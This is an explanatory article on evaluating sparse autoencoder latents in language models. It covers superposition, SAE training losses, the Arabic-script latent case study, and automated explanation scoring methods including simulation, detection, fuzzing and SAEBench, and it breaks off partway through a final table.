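# Judging whether sparse autoencoder latents are real concepts

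## What a sparse autoencoder latent is and what would make it a real concept

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It reconstructs each snapshot of that activity from a few active units, called latents, out of a very large set. Many latents activate on texts that share an obvious theme, such as DNA sequences or Arabic writing. Concluding that the language model itself works with that theme as a concept requires further argument, because several weaker claims about the latent could be true instead.

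### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers called an activation vector for every token, and later layers calculate from that vector. One can picture the vector as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number, often hundreds or thousands in total.

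Neurons are the entries that each pass through their own nonlinear function, and most of them do not stand for just one thing. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

Under the linear representation hypothesis, features correspond to directions in activation space rather than to single neurons. A feature here is a variable that the model represents, such as whether the text is in French. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), each feature has a fixed direction W, and features present with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on give the activation vector x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … A feature may depend on the text in a complicated way, as long as the step from features to activation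 vector is linear. The evidence for the hypothesis is mixed. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite the success of simple linear classifiers and of steering along single directions as evidence for it. They also list evidence against it, including features that spread over several interacting subspaces and algorithms that depend on nonlinear transformations. They treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings. SAEs have the same limitation because they can only output sums of fixed directions.

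Superposition is the further idea that a model represents more features than its activation vectors have dimensions. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. If a model uses these for features, then when one feature is active, others look slightly active too. This interference does little harm when features are rare, because they are seldom active together. Elhage and colleagues showed superposition in a toy network that had to represent five features with two numbers. When the features were always active, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

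Whether large language models do this is still a hypothesis, and finding polysemantic neurons is not enough to confirm it. Bricken and colleagues show why with a small calculation. Suppose a single neuron is either on or off, and the data contain four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for both, even though there is no superposition.

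### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition does occur, understanding an activation vector means working back from a short list of numbers to a much longer list of feature strengths. In general that is impossible. It becomes feasible when almost all the strengths are zero, and an SAE relies on this. For an activation vector x, the encoder computes the latents' activation values f:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

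E is a matrix with one row per latent, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

x̂ = Df + b

Each column of D is one latent's decoder direction, the vector which that latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Training adjusts all these numbers to lower the loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … )

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, known as an L1 penalty, and λ sets its weight. Researchers want to keep L0, the average number of active latents, low. But L0 does not change under small adjustments to the activation values, so it provides no useful gradient for training, and researchers use the L1 penalty as a substitute. They usually require decoder directions to have length one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking every activation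 value and lengthening the directions to match.

For example, let the activation vector be x = (2, 0.3), and let three latents have the directions (1, 0), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8). Use the same vectors as encoder rows, set b to zero, and set each entry of c to −0.2. The encoder values are 1.8, −1.16 and −1.64, so after ReLU only the first latent is active, at 1.8. The reconstruction is (1.8, 0) and the squared error is 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13. With λ = 0.4, the penalty is 0.72 and the loss is 0.85. A perfect reconstruction exists, with the first latent at 2.225 and the second at 0.375, but its penalty alone is 1.04. So the loss is lower when the SAE leaves out the small second component of x. The loss is also lower with the first latent at 1.8 than at 2.0, where it would be 0.89. This second effect is called shrinkage, and it means that an L1 penalty makes latent values too low for how strongly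 something is present.

Several later designs try to improve on this one:

- **ReLU**, the original, counts a latent as active whenever its encoder value is above zero and relies on the L1 penalty for sparsity.
- **TopK** keeps the k largest encoder values for each token and zeroes the others, which makes the penalty unnecessary.
- **BatchTopK** keeps the largest values across a whole batch of tokens, k per token on average, so that some tokens get more latents than others.
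- **JumpReLU** learns a separate threshold for each latent and leaves the value at full size once it clears the threshold.
- **Matryoshka** adds up the losses of several nested portions of the latent list, so that the earliest latents must reconstruct the vector on their own and tend to take on the more general concepts.

None of these losses measures meaning. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) points out that an SAE of unlimited width (number of latents) could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent per input. Such an SAE would be a lookup table and would explain nothing, so low loss is not evidence that any particular latent is a concept.

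### Four things "this latent is a real concept" can mean

People who call a latent real may be making any of four claims.

*Legibility* is the claim that the texts that activate the latent share a property a person can describe. *Detection accuracy* is the claim that the latent fires on all and only the instances of that property. Its two parts are precision, the share of the latent's firings that fall on real instances, and recall, the share of real instances on which the latent fires. F1, a common summary of the two, equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). *Recovery* is the claim that the latent's direction and firing match those of a single feature, meaning one variable in the model. *Use* is the claim that the model's later computation depends on what the latent detects.

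A latent whose twenty strongest activations all come from passages about weddings is easy to interpret. If a million tokens of text include 1,000 from wedding passages, and the latent fires on 500 tokens, 400 of them in those passages, its precision is 0.8 but its recall is only 0.4, for an F1 of 0.53. Someone who read only the strongest examples would not learn that the latent misses most wedding tokens.

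Suppose a better SAE has a wedding latent that fires on 980 of the 1,000 tokens and on ten others. Its precision is now 0.99 and its recall 0.98. The model may still have no variable for weddings. It might have one for religious ceremonies and another for parties, which in this corpus coincide almost only at weddings. The latent's direction might be the sum of those two variables' directions. If the two directions are perpendicular and equally weighted, the latent has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with each, whereas a true match would give 1. Elhage and colleagues draw this distinction when they remark that "cat" and "car" look like features while "cat + car" looks like a mixture.

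Or suppose the model does have a wedding variable and the latent matches it exactly. Later layers may still not use it, in which case setting the latent to zero (ablation) would not change the model's predictions.

The claims do not build on one another, though. A latent with a recall of 0.4 can still influence the output on the tokens where it fires. A latent can also matter to the computation without having a name in any human language. Elhage and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, the protein-structure system, which might rely on some chemical regularity that nobody has described. Some definitions also combine the claims. Barez and colleagues require a feature to be both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it, so under their definition recovery already includes a measure of use. Keeping recovery and use separate is helpful because an experiment that supports one may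 have no bearing on the other.

### Why there is no answer key

Researchers can't check an SAE against a list of a language model's features, as they would check an image classifier against labels, because nobody has such a list. Karvonen and colleagues say this is why researchers resorted to proxies such as sparsity and reconstruction error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) add in *SynthSAEBench* that without the true features, researchers cannot work out why an SAE scores badly.

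The gap affects the four claims differently. Legibility is a matter of human judgement, and researchers measure it by scoring written explanations of latents. They can test detection accuracy against labelled texts, but the labels reflect a person's concept, which may not be the model's. They can measure recovery directly only in artificial data where they have planted the features. They can test use in a real model by changing a latent and observing the output, but a changed output does not show whether the latent carried one feature or a blend.

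Even if each activation vector is a sparse combination of true feature directions plus noise, a method may not recover those directions. A method is *identifiable* if it is guaranteed to recover them, apart from their order and scale. Classical results guarantee this when the true directions are close to perpendicular, but when they overlap a lot, different sparse combinations can produce the same vector. Barez and colleagues think heavy overlap is probably unavoidable in large language models, and they advise treating an SAE's latents as one workable decomposition among several. The definition of a feature is also unsettled. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions: any function of the input, any property humans can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They prefer the last but admit that it is slightly circular.

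Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric to judge whether their SAE was working. They tried one based on information theory but found that it did not track how interpretable the latents seemed. Instead, they read latents by hand, checked how often each one fired, monitored the reconstruction error and ran tests on toy models.

### Information that is present and information that the model uses

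The distinction between information that can be recovered from a model's activations and information the model uses is older than SAEs. It comes from work on probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train with labels to predict some property of a text, such as the tense of its main verb, from the activations. A probe's accuracy reflects the information in the activations, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that information for its own predictions. For years many researchers took an accurate probe as a sign of how the model did its job. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review, explains that this inference is flawed because researchers train the model once, on its own task, and train the probe afterwards on a different one.

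Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this worry in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained sentence encoders to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From a large public dataset, they kept only the pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, which left 69,652 training pairs in which tense could not help with the answer. They trained other encoders on an ordinary sample of the same size, then probed both sets for tense. For one recurrent network, the probe's accuracy was practically the same after training on only past-tense pairs (82.8%) as after ordinary training (82.9%), where guessing gives 50%.

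Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the encoders started with. When the same type of network started from random word vectors, its tense score fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. That is still above chance, so some properties end up in activations even when the network doesn't need them. The wedding variable that no later layer reads is therefore a realistic possibility.

Finding out what information a model uses requires interfering with the model, and early studies that did this got different results. Belinkov describes a 2018 study by Giulianelli and colleagues, who shifted a language model's activations in the direction a probe indicated and saw it do better on sentences that test subject–verb agreement. They concluded that probes can find information the model uses. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar et al., 2020) instead erased properties such as part of speech, by repeatedly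 training linear probes and removing the directions those probes relied on. High probe accuracy did not reliably go with a large drop in the model's performance after the erasure. Both findings can be right for different properties, so use has to be tested case by case. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the distinction between available information and causal use as well established.

Each encoder row resembles a probe trained without labels. SAE training uses only the model's activations, not what the model does with them afterwards, so a latent might reflect a pattern in the text that the model doesn't use. Bricken and colleagues had a related concern that stronger decomposition methods might find features the model itself cannot read. They chose an SAE partly because its encoder is about as simple as one of the model's own layers, which makes the problem less likely but doesn't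 rule it out. *Representation in large language models* (2025) notes that a failed probe is poor evidence that information is absent, and the same surely holds when no latent for a concept turns up in an SAE.

### The Arabic-script latent

*Towards Monosemanticity* contains the best-known attempt to check several of these claims on one latent. In this 2023 study, Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on a transformer (the standard language-model design) with a single layer and 512 neurons. Researchers have since trained SAEs on models as large as GPT-4, but the study is still a useful example because it examined one latent so carefully. That latent, labelled A/1/3450, fires on Arabic, Farsi and Urdu text. Bricken and colleagues say they picked latents that were easy to analyse. Unlike most latents, this one can be checked against a computed score of how much likelier a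 string is in Arabic-script text than in the data overall, because the script occupies known blocks of character codes.

The shared script makes the latent easy to interpret, and the specificity test measured its precision. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, over 600 times the base rate. This share depended heavily on activation strength, rising from 25% among the weakest activations to 98% above an activation value of 5, so any precision quoted for this latent needs to come with the threshold used. The authors argued that strong activations matter more because they have larger effects on the output. That argument is safe for a one-layer model but less secure for deeper models.

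Sensitivity, which corresponds to recall, was weaker. In a random sample, the latent did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, but a different latent did. When the tokeniser split an Arabic character into several tokens, A/1/3450 fired only on the last of them, and yet another latent fired on the first. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the latent and the script score was 0.74. That is substantial, but the correlation also depends on precision and how strongly the latent fires, so it does not give the recall.

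Researchers ran three checks on how the latent affects the model's output. They first traced its decoder direction through the model's output weights and found that it raised the probability of a small cluster of tokens, mostly Arabic characters and the bytes that encode them. Next they set the latent to zero on real Arabic text. Predictions of Arabic-script tokens got worse, while the prediction of a full stop, which other scripts share, got better. Finally they gave the model the numbers from one to ten and held the latent at its highest observed value, and the model produced text consistent with the Arabic-script interpretation. The second check is the strongest evidence because the latent was already active on that text. Holding it at its maximum after a row of digits might put the model in a state it would never reach on its own. The SAE was trained without access to the model's outputs,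 so training did not build in the agreement between what activates the latent and what the latent does.

The evidence for recovery was the most indirect. The authors first ruled out that the latent was just a single neuron. They found that 27 neurons had sizeable weights in the latent's direction, and that the neuron whose activity correlated best with the latent responded to a mixture of non-English languages. They then trained a second transformer on the same data from a different random start, with its own SAE, and found a latent there whose activations correlated with the original's at 0.91. They took no position on whether models are composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they thought matches like this one suggested that features have some existence beyond a single model. The match makes it unlikely that the latent is an accident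 of one training run. But both transformers learned from the same text, and at least four latents in the first SAE jointly represent Arabic and related scripts. Two SAEs could split a broader Arabic representation in the same way without either model having a variable that corresponds to the piece.

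## Explaining a latent in words and simulating its activations

Reading latents by hand is too slow when an SAE has thousands or millions of them. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) automated the task for neurons. They had one language model describe a neuron in words and another predict the neuron's activations from the description alone. If the predictions are accurate, the description is presumably good. SAE researchers applied the method to latents within months, and it became the usual way to measure legibility.

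### How the method works

The *subject* is the model under study, in this case GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The *explainer* writes the descriptions and the *simulator* makes the predictions. Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 for both jobs. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) go through the procedure in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university class notes. For a neuron or a latent, it runs as follows:

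1. Run the subject on 50,000 text excerpts and record the activation on every token.
2. Pick out the 20 excerpts with the strongest activations and give the explainer examples from them, with the activation beside each token. The explainer writes a short description, such as "legal terms".
3. Give the simulator the description and some further excerpts without their activations. For each token, it predicts an activation on a scale from 0 to 10.
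4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the true activations.

If aᵢ is the true activation on token i, sᵢ is the predicted one, and ā and s̄ are their averages, the score is the Pearson correlation:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) ÷ √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the true activations, and a score near 0 means the description doesn't help predict them.

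The simulator's scale is arbitrary, so its predictions need calibration before their size can be compared with that of the true activations. Linear calibration fits the best straight line from predictions to true values. The calibrated predictions explain a fraction r² of the variance in the true activations, where r is the correlation between the two. Calibration doesn't change r, so r is a convenient score.

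For a worked example, take a latent that EleutherAI, a research group, uses to illustrate faulty explanations. It fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the explainer has described it too broadly, as "the word 'stop'", and the scoring text has these eight tokens:

| Token | They | don | 't | stop | at | the | bus | stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
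| Prediction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The activations average 1 and the predictions average 2.5. The numerator is 60 and the denominator is √(56 × 150), or about 91.7, so the score is 0.65. Calibration multiplies each prediction by 0.4, so the prediction for both occurrences of "stop" becomes 4, and the calibrated predictions account for 43% of the variation in the activations. With a correct description, the simulator would have predicted zero for the bus stop, and the score would have been 1.

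However, if the text had been "They don't stop at the red light", the broad description would also have scored 1. A mistake in a description lowers the score only if the scoring excerpts happen to include text where it makes the simulated activations wrong.

Bills and colleagues also proposed a more demanding test, called ablation scoring. It replaces the neuron's true activations with the simulated ones while the subject is running, and measures how much the subject's next-token probabilities change:

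ablation score = 1 − (average change with simulated activations) ÷ (average change with the neuron fixed at its mean)

Bills and colleagues measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Calibration matters here because the predicted values go back into the model. The test takes a lot of computing, so they mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

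### What it found in GPT-2

OpenAI's summary of the same title reports that GPT-4 wrote explanations for all 307,200 neurons. The vast majority scored poorly, but over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were "not very interesting". According to Atkinson and Feucht, scores fell towards the later layers and dropped sharply as the subject model got larger.

Polysemanticity was one likely reason that neurons were hard to explain, so the team also searched for directions in activation space that would be easier to explain. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction so that its activations correlated better with the simulator's predictions, and then repeated the last two steps. In layer 10 the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. This was an early sign that a layer contains directions much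 easier to explain than its neurons. But the search optimized the score, so a high final score is not independent evidence that the model uses these directions.

### How SAE researchers used the score in 2023

SAE training does not use explanation scores, which makes comparing latents with neurons on those scores fairer. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) made such a comparison in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They worked mainly with Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model, and trained SAEs on its residual stream, the vector to which each layer adds its output. They scored 150 latents and the same number of each of four alternatives: the vector's individual dimensions, random directions, directions found by principal component analysis, and directions found by independent component analysis.

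GPT-4 wrote each explanation from five strongly activating fragments of 64 tokens. GPT-3.5 then simulated the activations on five other strong fragments and five random ones, 640 tokens in all. Researchers call this mixture top-and-random scoring.

In the early layers, the latents scored far above every alternative. By layer 4 they scored about the same as independent component analysis, and in the final layer they had almost no advantage. The scores were modest. The first five latents in the layer 1 dictionary, which Cunningham and colleagues listed without selecting for quality, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, an average of 0.31. The latent for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, and the one for legal terms and court cases scored 0.19.

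Cunningham and colleagues worried that mixing strong and random fragments makes the task too easy, because a simulator can do well just by telling the two kinds apart. For example, if the true activations are 8, 2, 8 and 2 in a strong fragment and zero on all four tokens of a random one, a simulator that predicts 5 throughout the strong fragment and 0 throughout the random one scores 0.76, even though it treats every token in the strong fragment the same. When Cunningham and colleagues rescored everything on random fragments only, all the scores fell considerably, but the latents still scored higher than the alternatives, especially in the early layers.

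Cunningham and colleagues compared their latents with the individual dimensions of the residual stream, which are a weak baseline. There is little reason to expect those dimensions to mean anything on their own, and they turned out to be no more interpretable than random directions. In the model's MLP sublayers, which contain actual neurons, many latents were easier to interpret than the neurons, but many others never fired. In an SAE with twice as many latents as there were neurons, fewer than half might fire often enough to get a score. SAEs with fewer latents than the vector has dimensions also scored about as well as larger ones, so an SAE can get good explanation scores without having untangled superposition.

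Bricken and colleagues compared latents with neurons in the same one-layer model as the Arabic-script latent. They argued that the typical latent was interpretable and that latents were a more monosemantic unit of analysis than neurons. They also set out three conditions for a useful decomposition. First, people should be able to describe when each latent is active, in terms that hold up on diverse text. This is the only condition that a simulation score bears on. Second, people should be able to interpret each latent's downstream effects in a way that fits that description. Third, the latents together should account for a significant part of what the layer does.

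These comparisons are now mostly of historical interest. They gave researchers a good reason to move from neurons to SAEs, but they used very small models and a scoring method that turned out to have serious flaws.

### When a low score is the explainer's fault

A weakness in the latent, the explainer or the simulator lowers the simulation score. In OpenAI's results, scores for the same neurons rose when GPT-4 came up with possible counterexamples and revised its explanations using the activations on them, and also when the explainer was more capable. Atkinson and Feucht add that larger simulators did better than smaller ones but still worse than people.

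Cunningham and colleagues note that the language models of the time sometimes missed patterns that depended on the previous or next token rather than the current one. Latents in late layers may also be easier to describe by their effect on the model's output, which the explainer wasn't shown. So the low scores in late layers could mean either that SAEs work less well there or that the explainer had the wrong evidence.

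Explanations in ordinary language can also be too vague to simulate accurately. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of the GPT-2 explanations. It is unclear whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes pasta, or whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. If the simulator predicted the wrong activations in such cases, even a perfectly regular latent would get a mediocre score.

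In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) avoided this problem by leaving out the explanation. For each latent, they read five texts, four of which activated it, and tried to pick the one that did not. Across 56 latents from a small model, they were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This rose to 78% when the activating texts came from the strongest part of the latent's range. Because they did the task themselves, people with less experience of SAEs might do worse, but the result shows that a person can often recognise a latent's pattern without a description of it. A low explanation score is therefore weak evidence that a latent is meaningless.

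### When the strongest activations mislead

A high score can be misleading if the explanation is based only on the excerpts with the strongest activations, because the pattern in those excerpts may not hold in others.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) described this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, two years before the OpenAI work. They ran a large dataset of sentences through BERT, an earlier language model, chose a neuron in its final layer and read the sentences that activated it most. The sentences seemed to share a pattern, but it turned out to be illusory. The study provides evidence that the effect is general in BERT and attributes it to two causes. One is the geometry of BERT's representations, in which a direction may follow a concept only locally or only within one dataset. The other is that any ordinary collection of texts covers only a small part of the range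 of sentences people could write.

To illustrate the second cause, suppose a neuron responds to long lists of names. Its top sentences would all be cast lists in a collection of film reviews and team line-ups in a collection of sports reports. Someone who saw only one collection would confidently give the wrong explanation, and reading more top sentences from that collection would only make them more confident. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore recommend testing on several datasets. The argument doesn't depend on the unit being a neuron, so it also applies to latents.

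An explanation that fits the strongest activations can fail on weaker ones, even within a single dataset. Cunningham and colleagues show this for one dimension of Pythia's residual stream. Many of its strongest activations fall on apostrophes, but apostrophes explain very little of its middle and lower activations. Their SAE's apostrophe latent is much more specific, and its weaker activations fall mostly on other punctuation. However, two other latents cover the apostrophes in "I'll" and "don't", so "apostrophes" would be too broad a description for any of the three.

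Paulo and Belrose found signs of the same problem across many latents. They gave Llama 3.1 70B four texts from the strongest tenth of a latent's activations and one from the weakest tenth. It identified the weak one 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. If most latents stood for a single property that is either present or absent, strong and weak examples should look alike. The texts might differ partly in how strongly they show the property, as a very angry text differs from a mildly angry one, but Paulo and Belrose saw no clear evidence that latents generally work that way.

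### Huang and colleagues' test of the best explanations

Huang and colleagues checked how reliable the high scores for GPT-2 were. About 1,700 neurons, roughly 0.6% of the total, scored at least 0.8, and they took a random sample of 300. For each neuron they built two sets of test sentences. For the first set, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each into a sentence. For the second, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fit the explanation. In a manual check, they found over 95% of the sentences valid and removed the invalid ones.

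The neurons fired on 64% of the strings that fit their explanations, but only 50% of the strings on which they fired fit. Huang and colleagues call the first figure precision and the second recall, because they treat the explanation as a prediction of when the neuron fires. The names are reversed when the neuron or latent is treated as a detector of the concept, as in the wedding example. The average F1 was 0.56 either way, compared with 0.00 for randomly paired neurons and explanations.

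The explanations were informative but far from accurate. One neuron that supposedly responded to days of the week fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Another, supposedly for four-digit years, fired on "1959" but not on "2003".

The paper explains how such errors can coexist with a near-perfect score. OpenAI's score came from ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". None of the top excerpts will reveal the mistake unless "2001" happens to appear in one of them as well. If a fraction p of the corpus contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

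1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

With p at one in a thousand, that is about 0.5%. The explanation would almost certainly get a perfect score, although the neuron doesn't activate on half of what it describes. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) likewise criticizes most evaluations of neuron explanations for checking only whether the explanation fits the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly. They ignore weaker activations and don't check whether the neuron activates on everything that fits the explanation.

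Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero as firing, while OpenAI's score is a correlation, which gives most weight to strong activations, so part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Huang and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.1 between F1 and OpenAI's score, but every neuron in the sample had already scored at least 0.8, and a range that narrow makes a correlation hard to detect. Still, among these high-scoring explanations, a higher score did not reliably indicate a more accurate one.

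Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons affected the model's behaviour as the explanations implied. In one kind of test, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" while one neuron's activation is replaced with its activation on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001. They ran these tests for common concepts like numbers, verbs and locations, covering about 80,000 of the explanations. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Only the ones for numbers did better, and even those did much worse than neurons chosen by how closely their activations followed the relevant tokens. They never found a task in which changing a single neuron was enough. That could be because the model spreads a concept over many neurons, which is the problem SAEs try to solve, so these results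 shouldn't count against latents. The weakness in the scoring method does apply to latents, because SAE researchers used the same mixture of top and random excerpts.

### Sampling across the whole activation range

Explainers can be given examples from different parts of a latent's activation range instead of only the strongest excerpts, as Bricken and colleagues did. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of choosing the examples, using 40 examples of 32 tokens per latent. Explanations written from the top examples alone were concise and specific but missed the rest of the range. Explanations written from random activating examples covered more of the range but sometimes described the strongest activations less well. Taking examples from each tenth of the range could produce explanations too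 broad to be informative. Such a broad explanation may result from the sampling, or it may accurately describe a latent that has no single meaning.

Sampling activations more widely brings in the weak ones, but it can't expose the "2001" error, which lies in texts where the latent doesn't fire. Finding those texts means searching for the concept itself, as Huang and colleagues did. The results of wider sampling also still depend on the choice of corpus. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through an SAE trained on the model Gemma 2 9B, with about 131,000 latents per layer. On average, 15% of the latents never fired, compared with only 1% on a collection closer to the SAE's training data.

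Scoring on enough purely random text would in principle cover all these cases, but Paulo and colleagues estimate that a typical latent activates in less than 0.01% of contexts. At that rate, five random excerpts have less than a 0.05% chance of including any activation, and if the latent never fires, the correlation is undefined. A fair sample would need many thousands of excerpts, and simulation requires a prediction for every token in each of them. Paulo and colleagues argue that with activations this rare, most of what matters is whether the latent fires at all. They therefore replaced simulation with tests that need less compute, such as detection and fuzzing, in which a model uses the explanation to sort activating examples from the rest.

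## Asking a model to pick out the texts that activate a latent

Paulo and colleagues replaced simulation with sorting because, for a latent that rarely fires, predicting its average active value wherever it should fire and zero everywhere else captures most of the variation. On this view, an explanation is good if it lets a reader tell whether the latent fires on each text.

Sorting also costs far less than simulation. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of a yes/no test at under $700 for 100,000 latents, with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer and 100 texts per latent. The cheapest form of simulation, which relies on the scorer's probabilities for tokens in its own prompt, cost about $3,600. Providers of the leading closed models did not give access to those probabilities, so researchers using these models had to have them write out predictions token by token, which cost about $219,000 with Claude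 3.5 Sonnet.

The saving lets researchers use more text. Paulo and colleagues scored each explanation on 100 texts that activated the latent, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that did not. OpenAI computed its simulation score from ten excerpts.

### Detection, fuzzing, surprisal and embedding

In *detection*, the scorer gets the explanation and five texts in random order. It labels each text 1 if it predicts that the latent fires anywhere in it, and 0 otherwise. It doesn't have to identify the token responsible. The score is the share of correct labels.

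*Fuzzing* tests an explanation against individual tokens. Each text has some tokens marked. In activating texts, these are the tokens where the latent fired, and in the other texts they are arbitrary. The scorer judges whether all the marked tokens fit the explanation. In one example from the prompt, the explanation is about American football positions and the text is about offensive line coaches, but the marked tokens are "about" and "men", so the right answer is 0.

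*Surprisal* scoring measures how much the explanation helps a language model predict the text. For a text x and an explanation z, it calculates

V(x) = log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)

Here p is the probability that the scoring model gives the text, and z₀ is a stand-in explanation, "Various unrelated sentences". Subtracting the second term corrects for texts that are easy to predict even without a real explanation. If the explanation is right, V should be higher for activating texts. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen activating text has a higher V than a randomly chosen non-activating one, so 0.5 means the explanation doesn't help. If three activating texts have values of 8, 5 and 1, and three non-activating texts have 2, 0 and −1, the activating text has the higher V in eight of the nine pairs and the AUROC is 0.89.

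*Embedding* scoring treats the explanation as a search query. A small model turns the explanation and each text into vectors. The score is again an AUROC, but it uses the cosine similarity between text and explanation instead of V. Paulo and colleagues used a model with 400 million parameters and estimated the cost at $50 per 100,000 latents.

### Where the scores disagree

Paulo and colleagues calculated all four scores and the simulation score for 800 explanations of latents from Gemma 2 9B. The table shows the rank correlations between them. Its last row comes from a separate exercise with 81 latents, in which people rated on a four-point scale how well an explanation fitted the latent's activations in particular texts.

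| | Simulation | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | – | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Fuzzing | 0.75 | – | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | 0.44 | 0.73 | – | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Embedding | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.71 | – | 0.79 |
| Surprisal | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.79 | – |
| Human ratings | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

Fuzzing and simulation agree because both depend on finding the right token, whereas detection and embedding depend on recognising the right kind of passage. Simulation and detection scores have a correlation of only 0.44, so an explanation could easily rank near the top on one and in the middle on the other.

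One latent in layer 8 scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. The explanation described verbs that link a subject to additional information. When "is needed" was marked in a sentence, the scorer correctly accepted the marks. Without marks, it had little basis for telling which texts activated the latent, since so many English sentences contain such a verb. Another latent, for web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. Recognising a marked web address is easy, but the simulator also had to identify which parts of the address the latent fired on.

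Embedding scores can be too low or too high. For a latent that fires on words such as "plus", the simulation score was 0.73 but the embedding score was 0.43, because the sentences shared only that one word. For a latent whose explanation mentioned direction and movement, the embedding score was 0.74 but the simulation score was 0.04. Most of the activating sentences did mention motion, but the simulator picked the wrong tokens.

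Paulo and colleagues recommend using several scores. Combining fuzzing and detection seems the most useful, since a high fuzzing score with a low detection score suggests that the explanation includes the right tokens but omits the context required for the latent to activate.

### The SAEBench score and its 71% floor

Karvonen and colleagues based the automated-interpretability score in SAEBench, their benchmark suite for SAEs, on detection. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, ran it on 90 SAEs and set out the procedure in detail. For each latent, it goes as follows:

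1. Cut windows of 21 tokens from a corpus. Take 12 around the latent's highest activations, 7 around weaker activations (with stronger ones more likely to be picked), and 10 around random tokens.
2. Give the explainer ten of the highest windows and five of the weaker ones, with the active tokens marked. It writes a short description.
3. Shuffle the other 14 windows: two of the highest, two of the weaker ones and all ten random ones. Give them to the judge with the description but without any marks.
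4. The judge lists the windows in which it expects the latent to fire, or answers "None".
5. The score is the number of windows it classified correctly, divided by 14.

SAEBench uses GPT-4o mini as both explainer and judge. It counts a window as activating if the latent exceeds 1% of its maximum anywhere in that window. It averages the scores of 1,000 latents to score the whole SAE.

Unless the latent fires often, none of the ten random windows will activate it. A judge that answers "None" then gets those ten right and scores 10/14, or 71%, without having learned anything from the description. Balanced accuracy avoids this by giving both kinds of window equal weight:

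balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating windows picked + share of other windows left out)

The next table compares the two for some possible answers.

| Judge's answer | Activating windows picked | Random windows picked | SAEBench score | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "None" | 0 of 4 | 0 of 10 | 71% | 50% |
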